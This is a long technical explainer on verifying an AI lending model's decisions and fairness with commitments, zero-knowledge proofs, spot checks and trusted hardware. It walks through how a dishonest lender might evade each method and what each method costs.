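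By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to follow the passage. That is enough for a loan model, which can answer "approve" or "denied" with a single token, but a chatbot's reply may run to hundreds. FlashProve would take less than an hour to produce proofs for 300 short applications. The lender's model would always have to give its top-ranked answer, because FlashProve doesn't check answers that a model picks partly at random.

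The lender can also save time by proving several records together, because much of the proving time depends on the weights, not the inputs. Lim and Yong proved selected parts of a run that combined 12 requests to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. This took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for 12 separate proofs.

The lender has to commit to the weights in a form that its proof system can open efficiently. If it published only a SHA-256 hash of the weight file, it would have to hash the whole file again within every proof. A commitment that opens efficiently takes longer to make, but the lender can reuse it for every later proof. For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong spent 5.4 hours loading the model, converting it to integers and committing to its weights.

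### Proving a few chunks of one run

Lim and Yong's method, used earlier to illustrate grinding, reduces the computation needed for a proof by covering only part of a run. The provider divides the model into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next. A random draw then selects which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last as well, to show that the run starts from the stated input and ends at the stated answer.

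Proving seven of TinyLlama's 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47. For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong committed to 163 chunks and proved five, which took 1,259 seconds on a computer with two terabytes of memory. The auditor could check the 4.6-megabyte proof in 46 seconds without the weights. Proving was much faster than running the integer version of the model, which took 13.5 hours with a limit of eight tokens.

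A lender could turn "denied" into "approve" by falsifying only one chunk. It would run the committed model honestly up to that chunk, replace the chunk's output with numbers that lead to "approve", and run the rest honestly. The 70-billion-weight test drew three of the 161 chunks other than the first and last, so a single false chunk among them had a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of being selected.

Suppose the lender has done this to 1% of its records. With full proofs, a random sample of 300 records has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the lender proves only three random chunks per record, the auditor's chance of catching the lender with that sample falls to about 5%, and the auditor would need to sample about 16,000 records to have a 95% chance. If the lender had instead run another model from start to finish and committed to that run, nearly every chunk would be false, and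 the auditor would almost certainly notice.

Longfellow spreads out the committed numbers so that a few random openings expose a single false one. Lim and Yong's prototype doesn't do this, so a false chunk goes undetected unless the random draw selects it. The prototype also isn't zero-knowledge, and the prover ran the trusted setup itself, which a real audit couldn't allow.

### Following a random path through the network

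Anchuri and colleagues avoid proofs of arithmetic altogether. The provider runs the model and commits to the output of every neuron with a Merkle tree. The auditor then follows a random path backwards:

1. It picks a random neuron in the last layer.
2. The provider opens that neuron's output, the outputs of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. The auditor recalculates the neuron's output and compares the two values.
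4. It picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

For Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit and a few thousandths of a millisecond for each opening. The auditor checked the result in 12 milliseconds, on the same computer where zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. The openings total about 3.4 megabytes and reveal actual weights and neuron outputs to the auditor, so this method doesn't suit a lender that wants to keep its model secret.

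The method works best against a provider that runs a different model and reports that model's calculations honestly. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with the version its developer trained further for chat. The average difference between the two grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, which is why they follow a path instead of checking isolated neurons. They also tried to forge neuron outputs that would pass the check. Across about 3.5 million paths, the smallest difference any forgery achieved was 0.37, where a perfect forgery would score zero.

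A cheat that alters only one neuron is much harder to catch. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the altered one, so the auditor would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues argue that their analysis also covers arbitrary cheating when a model has only two possible answers, since the cheat can only flip the answer. That looks doubtful for "approve" and "denied", because the lender could alter one neuron in a wide layer until the answer flipped, then calculate everything after it honestly.

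*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes another check that adds little computation. The paper reports that the provider's extra work took less than 1% of the running time in a 512-token test on a model with 13 billion weights. But as Lim and Yong point out, a false calculation can lie outside the part that the auditor checks, as it can with their own method.

### When honest runs disagree

So far, the auditor has expected the committed model to give exactly the same answer every time. On ordinary AI hardware it may not, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right. It gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many cores, and the order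 of the additions can depend on the software and on how many requests the processor handles at once.

Lim and Yong ran the same model on the same input several times on one graphics processor. In four of 20 comparisons, the output differed from the first run. Such differences wouldn't change the decision for most loan applications. But if the cut-off is 0.5 and an applicant scores 0.50001 on the lender's computer and 0.49999 on the auditor's, the two computers give opposite answers. The lender's claim about its model fails if any logged answer differs, so an honest lender could fail the check because of rounding.

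Integer arithmetic removes this variation, but the integer model differs slightly from the original. Lim and Yong compared TinyLlama's integer version with the original at 334,705 positions in Wikipedia texts, and the two ranked the same token first only about 85% of the time. An earlier integer version produced nonsense because it kept too few digits in the numbers passed between layers. Solberg found 86.3% agreement with the original for Qwen2.5-32B.

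When the two models differ, the integer version isn't necessarily wrong. In Lim and Yong's test, the original predicted the actual next token 50.5% of the time and the integer version 49.2%. But a proof about the integer version provides little evidence about an answer that the original gave. The two versions are also more likely to differ on longer answers. In a small test with 16 prompts, all eight tokens matched only 31% of the time.

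The simplest remedy is to use the integer version for the real decisions. The lender would test and approve it as version 3.1, commit to its weights and log its answers, so every honestly logged answer would match exactly. Solberg built software to serve Qwen2.5-32B this way. It generated text slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, but at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32 at once.

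Allowing a small error at every layer is a less reliable remedy. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Or Zamir in which a cheating provider combines the tiny errors allowed at each layer to produce a result it chose. Path checks on an ordinary model also have to allow some error, because an honest provider's rounding may differ from the auditor's.

### Measuring the distance from an ideal run

Guo and colleagues' IMMACULATE framework lets the provider keep its ordinary model and measures how far its calculations depart from an ideal run. To choose each token, a language model computes scores called logits and converts them into probabilities. The provider first commits to a high-precision version of its model, then commits to the logits behind each answer as it serves customers.

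After the disguised auditor receives an answer and demands a proof, the provider reruns the request on the high-precision model. It makes that model follow the tokens in the original answer, because one different token early on could change the rest of the text. The provider then proves how far apart the two sets of probabilities are at each token.

One measure of this distance is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities. If the served model gave "approve" a probability of 62% and "denied" 38%, and the ideal run gives 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.02. Guo and colleagues found that large distances are rare in honest runs. They measured how often the distance exceeded 0.1 when a provider claimed to serve LLaMA3-70B at the usual 16-bit precision:

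| What the provider ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 |
|---|---|
| The model at 16-bit precision | 0.017% |
| The same model at 8-bit precision | 1.7% |
| A model with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion | 11% |

The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed the threshold. Recording the logits slowed the service by 1% or less.

The earlier figure of 3,000 audited requests is based on a provider that cheats on at least 10% of all requests. If the provider cheats on only 0.1% and the test catches 1% of the cheating, an audit of 3,000 requests has only a 3% chance of exposing it. The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor. This is plausible for a chatbot, but a lender checks each applicant's credit history, so the auditor would need 3,000 convincing applicants.

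The lender could instead commit to the logits of every real decision when it logs the record, then prove the distances for the 300 sampled records. If each decision were one token and the rates in the table applied, the average number of sampled records with a distance above 0.1 would be about 0.05 for an honest lender, five for one using the 8-bit model and 33 for one using the smaller model. The auditor could therefore detect either substitution if the lender had made it throughout the quarter, but could still miss it if the lender had altered only a few decisions.

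Guo and colleagues present IMMACULATE as a way to avoid trusted hardware, but their prototype still relies on it. Instead of producing a cryptographic proof, the prototype runs the high-precision model inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so an auditor would have to trust Intel. Running the model there takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference.

### Letting someone re-run the model

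Re-running the model takes no more computation than making the original decision did. An auditor who has the weights and the 300 sampled records can run a small credit model on all of them within seconds. If the model uses integer arithmetic, the answers should match the logged ones exactly. The auditor needs to trust only their own computer and the hashes that tie the weights and records to the lender's commitments.

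But the lender and its applicants must then trust the auditor with everything, which is what the audit was meant to avoid.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a way for an auditor to settle disputes without re-running a large model itself. Two servers run the model and commit to every step. If their answers differ, the auditor compares their results at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of the half where they first diverge, and keeps halving until it finds the first disputed step. For a run of 1,048,576 steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, and the auditor checks only the disputed step. The method works if at least one server is honest. Both servers still need the weights and the application, so it reduces the auditor's work but not the number of parties who see the data.

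### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read or change. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how an outsider can check what is running there through remote attestation. The processor measures the program by hashing its code and configuration, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The auditor checks three things:

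- The signature leads back to the manufacturer.
- The hash matches the program that both sides approved.
- The report includes a fresh random number that the auditor sent, so the lender can't reuse an old report.

The lender could load its weights and a sampled record into such a program. The program would check the weights against the commitment and the record against the Merkle root, run the model, and sign either "match" or "no match". The auditor would learn the same single fact as from a zero-knowledge proof. Guo and colleagues cite a measurement in which protected mode adds about 20% overhead to running a model on an H100, whereas Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself.

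Hardware can also show that a model gave its answer at the time of the decision, which a later proof can't. In Bicakci's design for judging grant proposals, the program signs a record of each evaluation as it happens. The record contains the time, the output, and hashes of the model, the original submission and the cleaned-up text that the model read. If the lender made its loan decisions this way, the auditor could confirm that the approved model produced the answer in April, not just that it would give the same answer now. The hash of the original file would also help the auditor check whether the lender had altered the application before the model read it.

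In return, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its design and the service that certifies its keys. A flaw in any of them could let the lender forge an attestation or let outsiders read the weights. Both sides also have to inspect the program, because the hash shows only that it is the one they approved, not that it does what they intended. Companies are already developing such systems for large models. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes protecting model weights and users' data by encrypting them so that only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read them.

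In April 2026, Bicakci judged zero-knowledge proofs too expensive for models with tens of billions of weights. FlashProve has since made them affordable for audits of a few hundred records. Hardware is still far cheaper for a lender that wants evidence for every decision in real time.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what the auditor sees and in the kind of cheating they tend to miss:

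| Method | Computing cost | What the auditor sees | Whom or what it must trust | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the model | One more run | The weights and the record | Its own computer | Little, if the arithmetic is exact |
| Trusted hardware | About 20% more than an ordinary run on an H100 | Whether the answer matches | The chipmaker and the approved program | Cheating through a flaw in the hardware |
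| Full zero-knowledge proof | Often tens of times an ordinary run, or more | Whether the answer matches | The proof system and its circuit | Little, if the circuit is correct |
| Proof of a few chunks | Less than a full proof | The input and answer, and possibly hints about the weights | The same, plus a fair draw | One false chunk |
| Random paths | Milliseconds | Some weights and neuron outputs | A fair draw | One altered neuron |
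| Disguised requests with distances | Up to 1% on every request, plus the proofs | Its own requests and the distances | The proofs, or the chipmaker in the prototype | Cheating on a small share of requests |

For a small credit model, a full zero-knowledge proof of every sampled record is the best choice. Wang proved a small feed-forward block, a pair of layers much like those in a simple credit model, in 6.3 seconds on one ordinary processor. The auditor could check the proof in about 22 milliseconds. EZKL, an older tool, took 19.3 seconds for a small block on the same processor. At Wang's speed, 300 such proofs would take about half an hour.

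Combining records could make this much faster. On a laptop, Lim and Yong took 1.6 seconds to prove a block that applied the same 530,000 weights to 128 sets of inputs. If each set were one applicant, three proofs would cover the whole sample in about five seconds. The lender would have to add zero knowledge and the Merkle paths, but even if the proofs then took several times as long, that would be trivial once a quarter. A model this small also runs quickly in integers, so the lender can use the integer version for its real decisions and avoid disputes about rounding.

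If the lender uses a large language model with public weights, an auditor who may read the applications can re-run the model, or use Solberg's proofs if the auditor lacks the hardware. If the weights are secret and each decision is a single token, a FlashProve proof for each sampled record is now practical, as long as the lender serves the same integer model that it proves. For long answers, or when the lender needs evidence for every decision, trusted hardware is more practical.

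A customer can use disguised requests to check whether an AI company routinely serves a cheaper model than it advertises, but these requests can't show whether the committed model gave the answer in record 615,002. Proofs of a few chunks aren't reliable enough for that either, because a lender can change one person's decision by falsifying a single chunk.

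## Auditing a whole log: proofs over every record, spot-checks on a few

For each record, the auditor needs to check that the decision obeys the lending limits and that the committed model produced it. Checking the limits in a zero-knowledge proof takes only a few constraints, but checking the model means running all of it inside the proof, which can take millions. The lender can therefore prove that all 1,048,576 records obey the limits and leave the model check for a few records chosen at random.

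OATH uses this design to show that a model approves two groups of people at similar rates. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) give the newest account of the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*. They object that earlier methods either test a model on a fixed dataset, which can't guarantee fair treatment of later applicants, or require too much computation at scale. They describe OATH as a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which one side commits to many items and the other examines some at random. If those are sound, nearly all the rest probably are too.

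The fairness gap is the difference between the two approval rates. If the lender approves 60% of applicants under 65 and 50% of older ones, the gap is 10 percentage points, or 0.10. The lender and the auditor agree beforehand on the largest gap they will accept, written θ (theta).

### Certifying the model

The lender first commits to its model and to a set of past applications, called the calibration data. The model gives each applicant a score, and the lender looks for a cut-off for each group that keeps the gap on these data within θ. It searches privately, because trying many cut-offs inside a proof would be slow. It then proves in zero knowledge that the cut-offs it chose meet the limit.

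Suppose a lender settles on a cut-off of 60 for younger applicants and 55 for older ones. Discrimination law may forbid this, in which case the lender would need one cut-off for everybody and might have to change the model to meet θ.

This certificate is weak evidence by itself, because the lender can choose calibration data that make an unfair model look fair. Luck and colleagues note that OATH can fall back on evidence from real customers when this happens. Of the nine schemes they reviewed, only OATH and FairProof, which gives each customer a certificate with their decision, keep checking a model while it is in use. Luck also worked on OATH, so the review isn't an independent assessment of it.

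### Signed applications and answers

Once the model is in use, each decision goes through four steps:

1. The applicant and the lender together generate a random number r that neither of them controls.
2. The applicant sends the application q, with a signature that covers q and r.
3. The lender checks the signature, runs the model and returns the answer o, with a signature that covers q, r and o.
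4. The applicant checks that signature and sends the auditor the hash H(q, r, o).

The number r supplies any randomness the model needs. It also works as a salt, so the auditor can't guess an application from its hash.

The auditor then has a list of hashes that the lender didn't write. If the lender drops a decision from its log, one of those hashes will match no record. The signatures would also have helped the person behind application 48,213, whose income a clerk mistyped as $25,300. If the applicant had signed an application that gave $52,300, the lender's software would have rejected the clerk's version before it reached the model.

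An applicant could send the auditor a false hash to make the lender look dishonest. The lender can then produce the signed application, and the applicant can't produce the lender's signature on a different answer. But settling the dispute this way reveals the application, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026), an MIT student project that extends OATH.

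### Counting approvals in every record

At the end of the quarter, the lender commits to every application, random number and answer. OATH uses a kind of commitment that makes adding up hidden values very cheap. The auditor holds a secret number Δ (delta) and a separate secret K for each hidden value x. The lender holds x and a tag:

M = K + Δ × x

A setup protocol gives the lender its tags without revealing x to the auditor, or K and Δ to the lender. Here are three answers, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "denied". The arithmetic is modulo 97 and Δ is 20:

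| Record | x (lender) | K (auditor) | Tag M (lender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | 1 | 33 | 53 |
| r1 | 1 | 71 | 91 |
| r2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Sum | 2 | 19 | 59 |

The lender announces two approvals and the tag 59. The auditor calculates 19 + 20 × 2 = 59 and accepts the count, without learning which two applicants got loans. To claim three approvals, the lender would need the tag 79, which it can find only by guessing Δ. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 97 here and almost zero in a real system, where the numbers are far larger.

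Only the auditor can rely on these tags. Anyone who knows K and Δ can compute a valid tag for any number, so a court would have to take the auditor's word for the result. A court could check the proof itself if the challenges came from a hash.

For each group, the lender counts the members (N) and the approvals (c) over the whole log. It then proves that

|c_a/N_a − c_b/N_b| ≤ θ

Suppose a log has eight records, with three of four people approved in one group and two of four in the other. The gap in approval rates would be 0.25. The lender tells the auditor the size of each group but keeps the approval counts secret. The auditor learns only that the gap is within the limit.

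### Checking a few records from each group

The count covers every record, but the lender could have committed to invented answers. So the auditor draws ν (nu) records at random from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model gives the recorded answer for that application, and that hashing the application, random number and answer gives the value the applicant sent.

An auditor who draws equal samples from each group is more likely to catch false records in a small group. Suppose 5% of the lender's applicants, or 52,429 people, are over 65. Falsifying 1% of their answers, or 524 records, changes the gap by one percentage point. A sample of 7,600 from the whole log would include about 380 older applicants and would miss all the false records about 2% of the time. If the auditor instead draws 3,800 of the 7,600 from the older group, the chance of missing them all falls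 below 1 in 10^16.

The auditor has to draw these samples without learning which group each person belongs to. It sends the lender two lists of numbers in random order, one for each group. The lender assigns the numbers to the group's members in the order they appear in the log and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. Anyone with a number from 1 to ν is in the sample.

### How much cheating can escape

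OATH comes with a theorem about how well these checks work. If the lender's cheating shifts the measured gap by ε (epsilon), the auditor catches it with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

The proof starts from the fact that changing one answer in a group of N people moves that group's approval rate by 1/N. To shift the gap by ε, the lender has to falsify a share p_a of one group and p_b of the other, where p_a + p_b is at least ε. At least one of these shares must then be ε/2 or more. A random sample of ν records from that group misses every false one with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^ν.

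OATH's developers recommend 7,600 checks in total, or 3,800 per group. If the lender's two groups were the same size, the theorem would give these limits:

| Shift in the gap | False answers needed | Chance of escape, ν = 1,000 | Chance of escape, ν = 3,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,243 | at most 0.67% | at most 5.3 × 10^-9 |
| 0.5 points | 2,622 | at most 8.2% | at most 0.0074% |
| 0.25 points | 1,311 | at most 29% | at most 0.86% |

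In one place, the 2024 version of the paper gives about 5.3 × 10^-9 for ν = 1,000. That doesn't fit the theorem, and the figure is actually for ν = 3,800.

For false answers, the bound is more conservative than necessary because it counts only one group's sample. However the lender divides its false answers between the groups, they must go undetected in both samples, so its chance of success is at most the square of the figure in the table, or about 0.007% for a shift of 0.25 points.

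The bound looks unsafe, though, when one group is much smaller and the lender falsifies people's ages instead of their answers. Suppose the lender approved half of the 52,429 older applicants. If it records 1,028 of those it denied as younger, the approval rate for older applicants rises from 50% to 51%. The false records are now mixed in with those of nearly a million younger applicants, so 3,800 draws from that group will miss them all about 2% of the time, whereas the theorem's bound is about five times in a billion.

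Changing the group on the false records moves them to one where each is less likely to be sampled. The 2024 proof does not account for this. According to the proof, changing someone's group only changes the sizes of the groups, and the argument still holds. In Rathi and colleagues' description of OATH, applicants also commit to their group and the audit validates these values. If it validates them for every record, the problem goes away.

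### What an audit costs

The OATH paper reports timings from one laptop that ran every party's part of the protocol. Certifying a model took about 10 seconds with 2,000 calibration records and 157 seconds with 45,000. Each application took about a quarter of a second to answer. Auditing a logistic regression, a simple scoring formula of the kind many lenders use, took about 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) with 7,600 checks. Checking the hashes took most of that time.

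The developers put the total time for certification and audit at about 97 minutes for a tiny neural network and a million decisions, nearly as many as in the lender's log. The time rises steeply with the size of the model. For an image-recognition network with 23.5 million weights, they estimated 71 days, nearly all of it for some 18,000 proofs that the model gave a particular answer. Of those proofs, 10,358 were for the calibration data. A proof for each of the million decisions would have taken more than ten years.

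These estimates relied on Mystique, a proof system from 2021. At nine seconds per passage, FlashProve could prove 7,600 answers from a far larger model in about 19 hours.

Hashes have also become faster to prove. The lender's log needs about seven million SHA-256 blocks if each record fills five blocks and each inner node of the Merkle tree takes two. At Flock's speed of 42,000 blocks per second, the lender could prove in about three minutes that every record lies under the published root. If Flock develops beyond a prototype, it may be practical to check every hash instead of a sample.

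### What the auditor learns and has to assume

Besides the size of each group, the auditor learns which applicants' hashes are in the sample, and this reveals a little about them. Only 5% of the lender's applicants are over 65, but half of those in the sample are, so the auditor knows that each sampled applicant has a 50% chance of being over 65. OATH has a slower version that hides who is in the sample.

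OATH assumes that the lender, the auditor and the applicants don't collude. If the auditor gave the lender Δ, for example, the lender could forge any count. OATH also assumes that every applicant is real. If the lender invented about 13,100 older applicants and its model approved them all, the approval rate for that group would rise from 50% to 60%, closing the 10-point gap. The auditor's checks would all succeed, because the model did approve those applications and the hashes would match. The credit bureau's list could expose the fake applicants.

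The developers also assume that applicants tell the truth and rely on the law to punish those who lie about their income.

For a lender, the hardest assumption to meet may be that applicants send their own hashes. Most people apply through the lender's website or app, so the lender's software would sign the application and send the hash. That software could leave out the decisions the lender wants to hide, so the auditor would have to supply or inspect that part of it.

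*AudiFair* certifies a model entirely before anyone uses it, so it doesn't rely on customers. The two sides generate the test data by tossing coins, so that neither can manipulate the data. The result can't show how the lender treated the people who applied between April and June.

### An exact count for the lending limits

The lender can use the same design for its claim that fewer than 1% of decisions broke the lending limits. It would commit to a copy of every record, prove how many break the limits, and let the auditor check a random sample of the copies against the Merkle root.

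An honest lender is much more likely to pass this check than one requiring 300 clean records, which a lender with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,146 decisions, would probably fail. The full count shows that 3,146 of the committed copies break the limits. For the real number to be 10,486 or more, at least 7,340 copies, or 0.7% of the log, would have to be false. Checking 427 random copies would then find at least one false copy 95% of the time. An honest lender has no false copies, so it always passes.

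If the lender can also prove that every copy is under the root, it doesn't need a sample, and the count is exact for the log as published. The auditor would then need random checks only for the claim that the committed model gave every answer.

### One decision among a million

Checking 7,600 records protects an average well, but not a single decision. If the lender changes one answer from "approve" to "denied", the auditor has a 7,600 in 1,048,576 chance of sampling it, or about 0.7%. If older applicants are a small group, the chance is 7.2% for each of them and 0.4% for anyone else. The change also moves the gap by far too little to notice.

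In OATH, the applicant holds the lender's signature on the answer. They could demand a proof that the committed model gives that answer for their application, but they would first have to suspect something was wrong.

A lender with a small model may be able to prove every answer. At the speed of Lim and Yong's laptop test, the whole log would take about 3.6 hours, using 8,192 proofs that cover 128 applicants each. Zero knowledge and the Merkle paths would add to that time, but even a few days of computing is reasonable if it exposes every altered decision. Spot-checks still make sense for a model of the size FlashProve handles, because proving the whole log would take about 109 days on a single H100.

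### What equal approval rates miss

An auditor can verify a property over every record and still have chosen the wrong property. Rathi and colleagues point out that a lender could approve the most creditworthy members of one group and the least creditworthy members of another. The two approval rates would match, even though the lender treated people with similar finances very differently.

OATH can also compare error rates, such as how often the lender denies good borrowers in each group. That requires knowing who would have repaid, which the lender can't observe for people it turned down.

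Rathi and colleagues add two tests that compare individuals. In one, any two applicants whose details are nearly the same, apart from the protected characteristic, must get the same answer. This would be very slow because the lender's log contains about 550 billion pairs of applicants. The test is also too strict for most credit models. Any model with a cut-off treats people on either side of it differently, and among a million applicants, two with nearly the same details will almost certainly fall on opposite sides. The auditor would learn only that some pair had failed, not which one.

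The other test changes only the protected characteristic, runs the model again and requires the same answer. It needs only one extra run per applicant. But a model certified by OATH's method can fail this test. If the cut-off is 55 for applicants over 65 and 60 for younger ones, an applicant who scores 57 gets a loan only if they are over 65. The auditor and the lender therefore have to decide which kind of fairness they want before they choose what to prove.

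### Proofs about how a lender trained its model

An auditor may also want to know what went into the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system built for such questions. The provider commits to its training data and final weights, then proves that training on those data produced those weights. A public source of randomness fixes the order in which training uses the data. Afterwards, anyone can propose a calculation on the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted images. The provider runs it privately and publishes the result with a proof.

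The lender could use this to prove that the training data for version 3.1 had no column for age. The proof wouldn't rule out other columns that reveal age indirectly, such as the number of years since someone opened their first bank account.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that an audit can cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on how precise the numbers were, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The models were small even by 2024 standards. Training needs more precision than running a model, because each step changes the weights only slightly and crude rounding can erase the change. Rounding to the nearest value instead of always rounding down improved accuracy by up to 11%.

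They think such proofs are worth paying for when the two sides can't find an auditor they both trust. A conventional auditor would need expert knowledge of training, strong security and access to the provider's trade secrets. The main cryptographic alternative, in which several parties jointly compute on hidden data, could cost $450,000 in data transfer alone for one small network.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, meaning the number and type of its layers. It also can't detect tampering with the training data, so a lender that invented its data could still prove that it had trained the model on them correctly.

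### When full proofs are worth the money

Arc, which Lycklama and colleagues published in 2024, aims to make audits more efficient by producing short receipts for machine-learning computations. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, it relies on commitments and statistical arguments, and doesn't require trusted hardware or a promise that the parties won't collude. It runs up to 10,000 times as fast as methods that commit to data by hashing. That figure doesn't compare Arc with a full zero-knowledge proof, so the lender can't use it to estimate the savings from switching. The receipts also get longer as the auditor demands more confidence.

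Scaramuzza and colleagues' own system, ZKMLOps, manages existing proof tools rather than introducing a new kind of proof. It tracks which model and data each proof refers to and records the audit's progress. A bank could use it to prove that an approved model gave a particular answer on approved data. Before the audit, the bank's staff write down its purpose, the stage of the model's life it concerns, what they will examine and which proof system they will use. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that the management software added a steady amount of time, which became negligible as the proofs grew larger.

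They compared full proofs with trusted hardware, sampling and computation shared among several parties. Priveri, which uses shared computation, hides test inputs among the real ones to catch a provider that departs from its committed model. It took 22.1 seconds on Llama-2-7B. It relies on the parties not colluding. Another system collects encrypted entries from participants on a public board and computes fairness measures from them. It has handled more than 1,000 participants, about a thousandth of the number in the lender's log.

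Scaramuzza and colleagues prefer full proofs for audits on demand because they think the cheaper methods can't match the combination of secrecy and certainty.

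## What to check besides the proof

A full proof guarantees only the statement encoded in its circuit. The lender's circuit enforces the 40% limit on repayments using the number 2i − 5r, where i is the income and r the repayments. If a programmer typed i − 2r instead, the circuit would enforce a limit of 50%. A loan with an income of $40,000 and repayments of $18,000, or 45%, would then wrongly pass. The cryptography would still work as designed, and the proof would not reveal the mistake. The auditor could find the mistake by asking for a proof about an invented record at 45%, which should be impossible to produce if the circuit is correct.

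### Testing the model on fresh data

Suppose the lender wants a certificate for version 3.2 of its model before using it. The auditor sends the lender 1,000 past applications with known correct answers. The lender then commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that the model gets 99% of them right. The proof is sound, but the lender could have tuned the model to those applications because it saw them before committing.

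Luck and colleagues show that such a certificate can mean little, because a provider that knows the test can prepare a model that does well on it and behaves differently elsewhere. In their experiments, a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy but have less than 30% accuracy on new data from the same source. Other models treated two groups almost equally on the audit data and about as unequally as possible on new data. The provider could succeed even if it knew only part of the audit data. Requiring a proof of correct training didn't help, and two standard statistical tests regularly missed the manipulation. Most of the experiments used decision trees, but preliminary results suggest that neural networks have the same weakness.

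Three of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed were vulnerable, and three more would be if providers used them with public test data, as the schemes' descriptions suggest they would. The cryptography in these schemes is intact, but it proves a result about one dataset, and an auditor usually wants to know how the model will treat future applicants. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues likewise conclude in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators must not rely on public datasets when a platform might manipulate its answers to pass an audit.

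The remedy is to change the order:

1. The lender commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random and sends them to the lender.
3. The lender proves how well the committed model does on those cases.

The cases must be independent of both the model and its training data. Drawing them with a randomness beacon isn't enough if they come from a public dataset, because the lender could prepare for the whole dataset. The auditor also can't reuse these cases for version 3.3, because the lender has seen them.

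Luck and colleagues work out how many cases this takes. Let t be the error rate that the auditor will tolerate and δ a margin. The model passes if its error rate on n fresh cases is at most t + δ, and the auditor then concludes that the true error rate is at most t + 2δ. The chance that a worse model passes is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

The same limit applies to the chance that a model fails when its true error rate is t or less. With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives 0.07%. If the auditor tolerates 5% errors, a model can pass with up to 7% errors in the test, and its true error rate is then at most 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, or 40,000. Because the formula holds for any error rate, it requires more cases than necessary when errors are rare. For a maximum error rate of 1%, the exact method used for the lender's sample needs only a few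 hundred records, all without errors.

If the auditor skips this check, a dishonest lender could pass with a model prepared for the test that then does worse in use. Ten new cases would usually reveal a drop in accuracy as large as 99% to 30%, because a model that is right 30% of the time would get at least nine of them right only about once in 7,000 attempts. But this requires knowing the correct answers, which for loans may take years to emerge.

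The auditor should check that the lender committed to its model before the first record was logged. The log for April to June passes this check because the lender committed to version 3.1 on 31 March, before the first application arrived, so it couldn't have fitted the model to those applications. If it had waited until July, it could have trained a new model to reproduce the logged answers, even if something else had produced them.

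### Values that the circuit leaves free

A circuit can encode the right rule and still accept false statements. The lender's circuit writes 2i − 5r as a binary number with six digits, b0 to b5, and requires each digit to be 0 or 1. For the loan with repayments at 45% of income, 2i − 5r is −10, which is 87 modulo 97. If the programmer forgets the requirement for b0, the lender can set b0 to 87 and the other digits to 0, and the loan passes.

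Cryptographers call such a circuit under-constrained. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a missing constraint lets a system accept 3 + 1 = 7 as well as 3 + 1 = 4.

Ordinary testing rarely exposes this fault, because honest software fills in the right values and every proof passes. The auditor needs an expert who will choose the hidden values freely and try to prove false statements. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that stayed hidden for years and could have let someone counterfeit coins.

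Automated tools find some of these faults. Kolozyan and colleagues tested six tools on 70 real faults in circuits written in Circom, a widely used circuit language. Given only the faulty code, the tools together found 32 of the 70 (46%). In whole projects, they found only 11 of the 56 faults that could be tested (20%). The tools did best on values that a programmer had calculated but forgotten to constrain, finding all of these in isolated code but only 20% in whole projects. They found no faults in the circuits' basic design, and only one of three cases where a circuit implemented its specification incorrectly, the kind of mistake that would turn the lender's 40% limit into 50%.

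A clean report from such a tool is therefore weak evidence. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, gives a stronger guarantee. But Kolozyan and colleagues found that current projects verify only parts of a proof system, and someone still has to write a correct specification. For a rule as short as the lender's, the auditor's best protection is to have two people who don't work for the lender read every constraint.

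### Faults in the software underneath

Many developers avoid writing circuits by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. The developer writes an ordinary program, a compiler translates it into machine instructions, and the zkVM proves that those instructions ran correctly. The lending rule would take only a few lines of code, which an auditor could read easily. But the auditor also has to rely on the zkVM and the compiler to work correctly.

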